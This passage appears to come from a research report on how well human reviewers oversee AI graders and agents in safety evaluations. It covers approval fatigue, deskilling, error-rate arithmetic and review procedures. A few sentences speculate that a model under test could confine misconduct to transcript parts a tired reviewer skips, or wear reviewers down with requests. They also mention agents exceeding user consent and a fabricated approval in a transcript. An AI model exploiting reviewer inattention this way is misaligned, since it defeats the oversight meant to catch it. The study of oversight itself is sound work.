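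In a later experiment, *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. More participants noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. This was true of people with a simple monitoring task and of people who had a complex one alongside other work, but people who had only the complex task noticed the failure equally well in both periods.

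That exception is encouraging for a reviewer who spends the morning on one difficult transcript, but a reviewer who approves summaries between meetings is more like the participants who missed the late failure. Both experiments lasted only minutes, so they can't show what happens after a reviewer has worked with the same grader for a year.

Checking less after a long run of correct verdicts is partly reasonable, since the run is evidence that the grader is good, but the run has to be very long. In the earlier example, a $50 check was worth making if the grader's error rate was above about 0.6%. The reviewer caught 80% of the errors in the verdicts they checked, so at that rate only about one check in 200 would turn up an error. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.6%, the reviewer would need about 600 checks in a row without finding an error, which would take 300 hours at half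 an hour per check.

Twenty checks in a row without finding an error are very little evidence that the grader is reliable. If the grader errs in 5% of cases, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would find none in 20 checks about 44% of the time. Whenever the developer replaces the grader with a new model, the reviewer has to start counting again.

### Approval fatigue

AI agents create a new version of this problem because many of them ask for permission before they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is commonly called approval fatigue. They add that an overseer must follow the agent's plan, tools and earlier actions, and that this information arrives faster than anyone can read it.

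Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. With a search engine, they argue, people evaluate results, while with an agent they have to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. They also think that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These are reasons why adapting may be hard, but they don't show that people fail to adapt. The evidence Mitchell and colleagues give for that failure is largely users' own reports and studies of other tasks.

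Companies that build agents report the same problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to approve each action. In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false ones. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes no measurements from him, so this is an experienced engineer's opinion.

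Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

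The overall result is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands without reading them properly. The evidence for a decline over time is weaker, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Tiredness and a long run of harmless requests could also have contributed, and this design can't separate their effects.

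Even if the decline is real, it explains few of the misses. If testers had refused 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and still missed about 874 instead of 910. Most of these testers were not reviewing carefully at the start, perhaps because a bad command in the test environment could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used the study to support replacing permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

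Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, put the figure at 93%. The share of refusals may therefore have halved within months, but the model also improved, and cautious users may have switched to other settings. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they still judge some of its work.

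Safety reviewers give both kinds of approval. Confirming one of thousands of scores is like answering a permission request, while signing off on the finding that the scores support is more like approving a plan. If the comparison holds, reviewers would become careless about the scores first. That would be hard to notice from how they discuss the final write-up, even though the write-up depends on the scores.

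#### Seven months of code reviews

The best records of individual reviewers over time come from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people for up to seven months in 2025 as they repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

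| | Reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews | Reviewers' latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In January, the reviewers in these projects approved agents' changes about 7 percentage points less often than people's. By June, they approved agents' changes about 10 points more often than people's, so they were not becoming more lenient in general. An easier workload is also an unlikely explanation, because the agents' changes had not become shorter.

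Comments fell as approvals rose, which is the main reason Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were approving out of habit. They argue that a reviewer who trusted the agents for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because even a reviewer who reads every line will leave fewer comments if the code gets better. All the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. The time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that time was probably spent waiting.

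The study therefore shows that people approve more as they gain experience with AI agents, though they still approved fewer than half of the changes in their latest reviews. It doesn't show that they catch a smaller share of the errors, and similar records from a safety team would have the same limitation. If reviewers overturned 8% of a grader's verdicts in spring and 3% in autumn, the grader might have improved, the reviewers might have stopped reading, or both.

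#### When approvals become training data

Approval fatigue could also change the AI. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training the AI on their approvals will make its output more confident and skimmable, and so even easier to approve without thought. They present this as a possibility and do not measure it. A developer that trained its graders on reviewers' sign-offs could get graders whose justifications satisfy reviewers without being more accurate.

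Someone could also cause this fatigue deliberately. The Singapore report describes Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks which wear people down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. If a model under test could predict which parts of a transcript a tired reviewer would skip, it could limit its misconduct to those parts, but this too is speculation for now.

### Losing the skill to judge

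Reviewers can recover from fatigue by taking a break and from complacency by reading carefully again, but they can't regain a lost skill for judging transcripts just by trying harder. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains how automation can cause this loss. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and deal with whatever it can't handle. People get out of practice because they no longer do the ordinary work, yet they have to step in when a situation is unusual and difficult, which takes more skill. Bainbridge concluded that people who supervise automation need more training than those who do the job by hand.

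Bainbridge was writing about people such as industrial plant operators, who may have to take over the controls in an emergency. Safety reviewers seldom have to take over an audit, but they do have to understand what happened in it, and they practise that whenever they read a transcript closely. The argument therefore applies much more to reviewers who approve summaries than to those who read the evidence. It also suggests that reviewers who check less can lose skill, since they stop practising when they stop opening transcripts.

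#### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, who studied doctors at four colonoscopy centres in Poland before and after the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the study and its weaknesses. After introducing the AI, the centres used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the AI arrived and 648 in the three months after.

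Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4%. This appears to be the clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite for a 6% fall. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

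The main objection is that the patients in the two periods may have differed. Patients were not randomly assigned to the period before or after the AI, and Zhou notes that the published paper does not make clear how all of the later patients ended up in the group without AI. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the doctors should have found more adenomas rather than fewer. Adjusting for age and sex left a clear decline, but other differences could remain.

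Budzyń and colleagues also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how many growths they find. If the doctors had started to rush examinations done without AI, or to treat them as less important, they would find fewer growths even with no loss of skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change in habits seems at least as likely. Zhou describes an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they had AI. A doctor who kept looking that way without AI would miss more growths, but might recover quickly once somebody pointed it out.

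Despite the overall decline, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062), and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before. These numbers show no sign of a dangerous loss, but they are too small to rule one out. The study had too few examinations to show whether all 19 doctors got worse or only a few.

#### A longer study that found no loss

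A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues suggests the opposite. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study in the journal *Endoscopy*, reports that over three years of continuous AI use, doctors' adenoma detection improved and stayed high even in examinations without AI, particularly among the best performers. Three years is a much better test of lasting skill than three months. But doctors may improve over that time for many reasons, and gains from ordinary experience could hide a small loss of skill from using AI.

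The letter also points to a more worrying result in the same data. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in examinations without AI than in those with it, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high without AI. The letter suggests that the AI drew doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have been sicker, although the letter describes the groups as well matched.

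If that explanation is right, the AI distracts doctors while they use it but doesn't erode their skill. A grader could distract safety reviewers in the same way by flagging many small lapses, such as flattery or minor exaggeration. The reviewers would record more problems than before and appear more productive, but they would spend less time looking for rare acts of sabotage.

In a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some of this gap exists because using AI had made doctors worse at unassisted examinations. Zhou considers this hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had already used AI. A safety team that compares reviewers with and without a grader would have the same problem if its "unassisted" reviewers normally work with one.

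The two studies make it plausible that experts do worse without AI soon after they start using it, but they do not establish a lasting loss of ability. Deskilling is a reasonable concern for safety reviewers, though there is no direct evidence of it among them. These reviewers may be more exposed to it than the Polish doctors, who still did many examinations without AI.

### Reviewers who never learn the skill

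Bainbridge noticed that the first automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. AI safety evaluation could reach the same point quickly. People who learned to test language models before AI graders were common had to read the output, but someone who joins an evaluation team now may see a score and justification on nearly every transcript from the first day.

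Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use AI while learning a task may never develop the skill they need to supervise it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested a related idea for Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs most when checking an AI's code.

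People who used the assistant learned less and were not significantly faster. Those who asked it to explain things did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code for them. The study was a single short session with a small group, and the quiz did not test what people remembered months later. It is still better evidence about newcomers than the colonoscopy studies, which involved only trained doctors.

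A new safety reviewer could go wrong in the same way. If they only confirm that message 20 contains the request for approval that the grader cited, they complete the review without practising how to follow an agent's actions from the request to the database log. After 500 such reviews, they might still be unable to find the false claim in message 47 without help. No published study has shown this, but it follows fairly directly from what the programmers did.

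A newcomer's lack of skill is also harder to detect than an expert's decline. If an expert used to find eight out of ten planted problems and now finds five, comparing the two results shows the decline. A newcomer who has always worked with an AI grader has no earlier results to compare, so nobody can tell how good they might have become without it. Until they leave, colleagues who learned without AI could provide a standard.

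Experienced reviewers can still be new to the subject of a particular case. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experts relied too much on AI when they worked slightly outside their own field, such as a skilled programmer using an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Similarly, an evaluator who knows a lot about biological weapons may be assigned a hacking transcript in a busy week. Their years of experience would not help them much with the command log, but could make them and their colleagues more confident in the result.

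### Learning where the AI fails

Experience could also make reviewers better, because someone who has seen a grader's mistakes knows where to look for more and can spend less time on the verdicts that are nearly always right. Data from Claude Code offer some support. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks.

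A user who stops approving every step but interrupts when something looks wrong may be supervising more intelligently, but the data do not show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Experienced users also attempt more ambitious tasks, which probably give them more reasons to interrupt, and people who found the agent frustrating may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

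One example of what there is to learn comes from Anthropic's engineers, who tested the automated check in Claude Code on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The check let 17% of the actions through. In most of the misses they examined, it had detected the danger but treated weak evidence as the user's consent to the action. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a code change without agreeing that it could overwrite the project's history.

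The grader in the Petri example made a similar mistake when it overlooked an invented approval. Suppose a grader wrongly clears 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and 30 of those errors are among the 100 transcripts in which the target claims to have permission. A reviewer with time to read 100 transcripts would come across about five of the errors if they chose at random, but 30 if they chose the ones with a claim of permission. Knowing the grader's weakness would help the reviewer more here than any realistic improvement in concentration.

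Reviewers can only learn this if they find out which verdicts were wrong, as Anthropic's engineers did from the labels on those 52 cases. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Reviewers' knowledge of a grader's typical errors can also go out of date when the grader is replaced. Anthropic announced successors to its September 2026 models in November. If a team updated its grader that often, reviewers would have about two months to learn each new grader's typical errors. If the new grader handles claims of permission well but misreads database logs, a reviewer who keeps checking the permission claims will find very few errors. They may then conclude that the grader has improved and check less.

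## How much assurance does a human signature add?

Nobody has published a catch rate for safety reviewers, but we can calculate how high it must be for their review to improve on the AI's verdicts. Numbers in this section are illustrative unless credited to a study.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Let e be the AI grader's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the false override rate. Two kinds of wrong verdict remain after review: the grader's errors that the reviewer failed to correct, and the right verdicts that the reviewer wrongly changed. The final error rate is therefore

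e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 verdicts, 100 are wrong, and a reviewer wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct ones. If the reviewer catches 60% of the original errors, they correct 60 and introduce 45, which leaves 85 wrong verdicts, or 8.5%. If they catch only 20%, they correct 20 and still introduce 45, which leaves 125 wrong verdicts, or 12.5%. That is worse than the 10% error rate without review.

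Review lowers the error rate only if the final rate is below e. Subtracting e from both sides gives the break-even condition:

ec > (1 − e)f

In the example, the reviewer must catch more than 45% of the grader's errors. By the same condition, the online participants who questioned GPT-3.5 needed to catch 54% of its errors to improve on its answers, but they caught only 38%.

A better grader makes the condition harder to meet.

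| Grader's error rate | Catch rate needed if the reviewer wrongly changes 5% of right verdicts | Highest tolerable false override rate if the reviewer catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 45% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 3.2% |
| 1% | Impossible | 0.6% |

A grader that is wrong 1% of the time makes 10 errors in 1,000 verdicts. A reviewer who corrected all 10 but wrongly changed 5% of the 990 correct verdicts would leave about 50 errors, five times as many as before. The reviewer would probably also miss some of the original 10. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which analyzes how much AI output people can check, notes that inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors.

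In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts reviewed an AI grader's scores for teaching videos after the researchers had altered some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. At those rates, changing every score they doubted would have reduced errors only if the grader was wrong more than about 19% of the time. In practice, they sometimes noticed an error without revising their own score. They scored the videos more accurately with the AI's help than without it, but that does not show that they were more accurate than the AI alone.

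By contrast, the AI overseers tested in *Beyond Accuracy* caught nearly every planted error, but the strictest also rejected 58% of correct recommendations, and 96% when the recommendations came with a detailed record of the work. If that overseer reviewed a grader that errs 10% of the time, even the lower rejection rate would leave more than half of all verdicts wrong.

### Weighing missed dangers against false alarms

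The break-even condition counts every error equally, but clearing a dangerous model may cost far more than investigating a harmless one. Consider only the transcripts that the grader has cleared. Let q be the share of them that are harmful, D the cost of leaving a harmful one cleared, and A the cost of a false alarm. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile if

q × c × D > (1 − q) × f × A

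Suppose 10 of 1,000 cleared transcripts are harmful. A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful transcripts and wrongly overrides 5% of the harmless ones finds six dangers and raises about 50 false alarms. Wrong verdicts rise from 10 to about 54, but the review still reduces total harm if a missed danger is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. If the reviewer catches only 20%, a missed danger must be about 25 times as bad. A poor reviewer can therefore be worth having when missed dangers are serious enough, even though the review makes the developer's verdicts less accurate overall.

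A reviewer who wrongly overturns the grader's flag lets a harmful transcript through as safe, which is worse than the needless alarm caused by wrongly overturning a clearance. A single false override rate combines both errors, so developers should measure the rate separately for flagged and cleared transcripts.

### What people find in the flags and a random sample

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 transcripts through a grader, and 30 of them are harmful. The grader flags 24 of the 30, along with 300 harmless ones. People read all 324 flagged transcripts and 300 chosen at random from the 29,676 unflagged ones. At half an hour each, this takes 312 hours.

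The grader is right about 99% of the transcripts but misses a fifth of the harmful ones, six in all. A reviewer who reads only the flagged transcripts won't find those six. Because only 7% of the flags are real, a reviewer who has grown used to false alarms may also dismiss some of the harmful transcripts that the grader caught.

Only the random sample could reveal the six misses. Each has a chance of 300 in 29,676, or about 1%, of being in it. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

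1 − (1 − 300/29,676)⁶ ≈ 6%

The reviewers will find nothing in the sample about 94% of the time, however carefully they read. They would have to read about 11,700 unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six.

If a reviewer finds no harmful transcripts in a sample of 300 unflagged ones, the developer can be fairly confident that less than 1% of all unflagged transcripts are harmful. If a share p were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless transcripts would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the 95% upper limit on an event's rate is roughly 3/n after n cases without the event.

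But 1% of 29,676 is about 297 transcripts, roughly 50 times the true number. The sample rules out large-scale grader failure but not six harmful transcripts, or even 200. A single harmful transcript may be enough to show that a model is dangerous.

The 1% limit also holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they read. If they recognise 60%, the limit rises to about 1.7%, or nearly 500 transcripts.

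A further assumption is that the cases are independent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI wrote 140 briefs without a natural error. If the briefs were independent, that would put its error rate below 2.1%, but they came from only 20 sets of source material, so they amount to fewer than 140 separate tests. Transcripts have the same problem when many come from one scenario. According to the paper, a developer needs about 3/q checks without an error to show that an error rate is below q. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged transcripts is harmful would therefore take about 3,000 checks that find no harmful transcripts.

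An upper limit is also a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends using other available information. For example, a developer might know from separate tests that the grader catches 80% of harmful transcripts. If reviewers have confirmed 24 of its flags, the expected total is 24/0.8, or 30 harmful transcripts, which suggests the grader missed six. That estimate is much more useful than the upper limit of 297, but only if the test cases were about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

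Random checks find more when errors are common. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food assistance payments. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only its flags, and 25 did when they also reviewed unflagged cases. Payment errors are far more common than six in 29,676, so safety teams can expect a smaller benefit from the same effort.

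### Why the error rates cannot simply be multiplied

If a grader and a reviewer each miss 20% of harmful transcripts, 4% will get past both only if their mistakes are independent. Engineers made the same assumption of independence about critical software, for which separate teams write several versions of a program in the hope that they will not all fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that the assumption does not hold.

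A human signature adds less assurance when the reviewer and the AI grader find the same cases hard. Suppose that of 100 harmful transcripts, 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. The grader and the reviewer each miss 5% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones, so each misses 20 in total. Even if they work separately, both miss about 13 of the same transcripts, because most of their errors are on the subtle ones.

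Reviewers catch even fewer of the grader's misses when they read its verdict first. Working separately, the reviewer would catch seven of the 20 harmful transcripts the grader missed. If the reviewer defers to the grader on half of those seven, 16 or 17 get through, about four times as many as multiplying their miss rates would give.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the mathematics for people who read mammograms with the help of software. In their model, the chance that the reader misses a cancer is

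P(reader misses) = P(reader misses | software misses) × P(software misses) + P(reader misses | software succeeds) × P(software succeeds)

where the vertical bar means "given that". They illustrate the model with invented but realistic numbers, in which the software misses about 10% of cancers and the reader about 19%. Multiplying the two gives 2%, but in their example both miss nearly 5%. The reader misses 46% of the cancers that the software missed and 16% of those it marked. Strigini and colleagues caution that a gap like this does not prove that the software influenced the reader, since the cancers it missed may simply have been harder to see.

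A developer doesn't need to separate these causes to estimate the final error rate. The catch rate already reflects both, because it covers only cases that the grader got wrong. But the developer has to measure it under real review conditions, with the reviewer seeing whatever they normally see. A reviewer's accuracy when working alone is not a substitute for this measurement.

Disagreements between people and an AI grader also give an incomplete picture of their errors. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared human labels with an AI grader's verdicts on whether AI models had given in to attempts to bypass their safeguards. Reviewers then relabelled all 84 answers on which the two disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the original human labels, so the grader had been right in about a fifth of the disagreements. The reviewers did not recheck answers on which the person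 and the grader agreed, so the review could not reveal shared mistakes.

#### A person or a second AI?

A person may still be a better second check than another AI. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models on 999 images, some of them synthetic. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84. The correlations between people and models were only 0.26 to 0.34.

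If two checkers each miss a share m of harmful transcripts and their misses have a correlation of r, both miss

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two AIs each miss 20% of problems (m = 20%) and their misses have a correlation of 0.75, both will miss the same 16%, so the second AI would catch only a fifth of what the first missed. With a correlation of 0.3, both would miss about 9%. These correlations come from judging images and may be quite different for transcripts.

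Models' errors show similar overlap on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI grader made many of the same mistakes. The overlap seems to grow as models improve, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

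*We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) does not treat a second model's agreement as verification. That model agreed with all 40 code review verdicts it checked, but 40 cases can show only that the disagreement rate is below about 7%, and the two models may share errors. A person who reads the transcript could offer a more independent check, but would lose some of that independence by reading the AI's verdict first.

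### Two reviewers who read the same summary

A second signature adds little if both reviewers rely on the same AI summary. Suppose 100 audits each uncovered a serious problem, but the AI summaries omit it in 20 of them. Each reviewer misses those 20, plus 16 of the other 80. Both reviewers miss the 20 omitted problems and about three others, for a total of about 23, compared with about 13 if their 36% miss rates were independent. Ten reviewers using the same summaries would still miss the 20 omitted problems.

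*From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal documents drafted by AI. The text doesn't show which precedent or fact is missing, so the only way to find out is to redo the work.

The example is optimistic in assuming that the reviewers judge the other 80 audits independently. In a draft handbook circulated by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, in 1980, Swain and Guttmann estimated that a checker misses 10% of other people's errors with written procedures and 20% without. They recommended assuming that a second checker would miss half of the remaining errors and that a third would catch none. Two checkers with written procedures would thus miss 5% of errors, rather than the 1% expected if their judgments were independent.

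They also described an assembly plant where inspection had stopped working as a check. When a worker tightened a part, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct force in his own instructions and watch the meter. Instead, he asked the worker for the figure. The worker watched the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. Anyone who assumed a normal inspection would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten. A safety reviewer who reads only the message that the grader cites is in much the same position.

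The handbook's figures are partly expert judgment. Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook's formulas for linked errors had no documented basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. One formula puts the second checker's miss rate, for errors the first checker missed, at (1 + k)/2, where k is the miss rate of an independent checker. If k is 20% and the first checker also misses 20% of errors, the second misses 60% of the errors the first missed. Together they miss 12% of all errors, instead of the 4% they would miss if they were independent.

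Yang and Park tried to estimate the strength of the link from the errors of students operating a simulated reactor. On a scale from 0% (independent) to 100% (the second error always follows the first), their results ranged from about 20% to 100%. The formula assumes 50%. But they had only eight pairs of actions, all consecutive steps in operating the reactor rather than one person checking another. A safety team can use the 50% as a warning against multiplying error rates, but not as an estimate for its own reviewers.

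In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace linked errors to a shared misunderstanding of the situation. They argue that a different team or a long delay may not correct it, but new information can if it is strong enough to change people's minds. By this reasoning, a second reviewer who opens the original transcript is more independent, and adds more assurance, than a senior manager from another department who reads the same summary as the first reviewer.

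### What a safety argument may claim

"Reviewed by a human" supports the claim that someone had an opportunity to object and did not. Without the catch rate and the false override rate, readers cannot tell whether the review reduced errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the reviewer may have seen too little, arrived too late, had no practical way to check, or lacked the authority to stop the process.

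Reporting how often reviewers change verdicts helps only a little. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing it, but frequent overrides don't prove that the review is good. Suppose a grader errs 10% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of its errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct verdicts overrides 10.5% of all verdicts, and the final error rate is 8.5%. A reviewer who catches 20% of the errors and wrongly changes 9.4% of the correct verdicts also overrides 10.5%, but the final error rate is 16.5%.

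Stronger claims need more evidence:

| Claim in the safety argument | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| A responsible person accepted the finding | Who signed, what they read and whether they could have blocked the finding |
| Most of the flags were correct | How many flags people read and how many they confirmed |
| The grader missed few harmful transcripts | How many unflagged transcripts people read, how they chose them, what they found and how often they recognise harmful ones |
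| Review made the verdicts more accurate | The grader's error rate and the reviewers' catch and false override rates, separately for cleared and flagged transcripts |
| A second reviewer made the finding safer | What each reviewer saw first, and how many of the first reviewer's errors the second one caught |

The developer with 30,000 transcripts could report that human reviewers confirmed 24 harmful transcripts among those flagged and found none in a random sample of 300 unflagged ones. If the reviewers recognise harmful transcripts reliably, the developer could add that the total is probably below about 320. To argue that the total is closer to 30, the developer would have to publish the evidence that the grader catches 80% of harmful transcripts.

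## Which review procedures keep human judgment independent?

A developer can choose what its reviewers see, in what order, and what happens when they disagree with the AI grader. The evidence favours hiding the grader's verdict at first and pointing reviewers to relevant passages without telling them what to conclude. Asking people to judge first gives limited protection by itself, because many abandon a correct verdict once they see the AI's. This evidence comes from experiments in other fields, mostly medicine and fact-checking.

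### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

In judgment-first review, the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the AI's. In the Petri example, the software would show the transcript but hide the grader's score of 2, its justification and the summary. The reviewer would enter a score and cite the messages that support it. The software would reveal the grader's score only after that, and the reviewer could then reconsider.

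A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave wrong suggestions for a quarter of the meals. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

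On the meals that the AI got wrong, people working without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 27% for people in the forcing groups. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% with immediate suggestions, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right.

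The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that judging before seeing the AI's answer works better than a 30-second wait. People also did best on cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least, so reviewers may look for ways around a procedure that works.

#### The heart-sound trial

A later trial is less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants classified each recording before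 seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own.

In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, so accuracy equals the share of errors caught. Participants who saw the AI's answer first caught 65% of the errors, and those who judged first caught 52%. Yet the initial verdicts of those who judged first did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. These participants often reached the right answer and then gave it up. They also became less confident in their initial verdicts, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they doubted themselves more than the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes.

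The gap in the last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. With 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The researchers had also paired each sound in that block with an image of a different recording, which may have confused people. But the trial is fairly good evidence that judging first offers little protection if people can freely change their answers afterwards.

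Other results are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about violence risk in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias among 373 participants. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

#### The order of opinions in diagnosis

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases and propose next steps with help from a customised GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who wrote their own first averaged 82%, up from 75% before they consulted the AI.

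The three-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten. But physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. Their higher scores don't show that they judged more independently. The AI alone averaged 87%, so deferring to it usually raised a physician's score, and the researchers did not test whether physicians would catch deliberately wrong advice.

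The trial also showed that an AI's second opinion can lose its independence when the AI sees the physician's answer first. Physicians who judged first then pasted their answers into the AI, which was told to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A reviewer's verdict should therefore stay hidden from the grader until the grader's own verdict is final. Software should enforce this order, since six of the 43 physicians in the judgment-first group did not always follow the instructions.

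Judging a case before seeing the AI's output added about a minute to cases that took roughly 11 minutes. It would add far more to transcript review, because a reviewer who now glances at a score would have to read the transcript. The extra time is the procedure's main drawback, but making reviewers read the transcript is also the main reason to use it against complacency.

The heart-sound trial suggests that the developer could improve review by keeping the reviewer's first verdict on record. Whenever that verdict differs from the grader's, the case would go to another person, even if the reviewer has since changed their mind. A correct first verdict would then still be considered if the reviewer lost confidence in it.

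The developer must also avoid revealing the grader's verdict by accident. A reviewer who receives only flagged transcripts knows what the grader decided about each one. Mixing them with unflagged transcripts hides the verdict, and it adds no reading if the team already planned to review a random sample.

### Releasing information in stages

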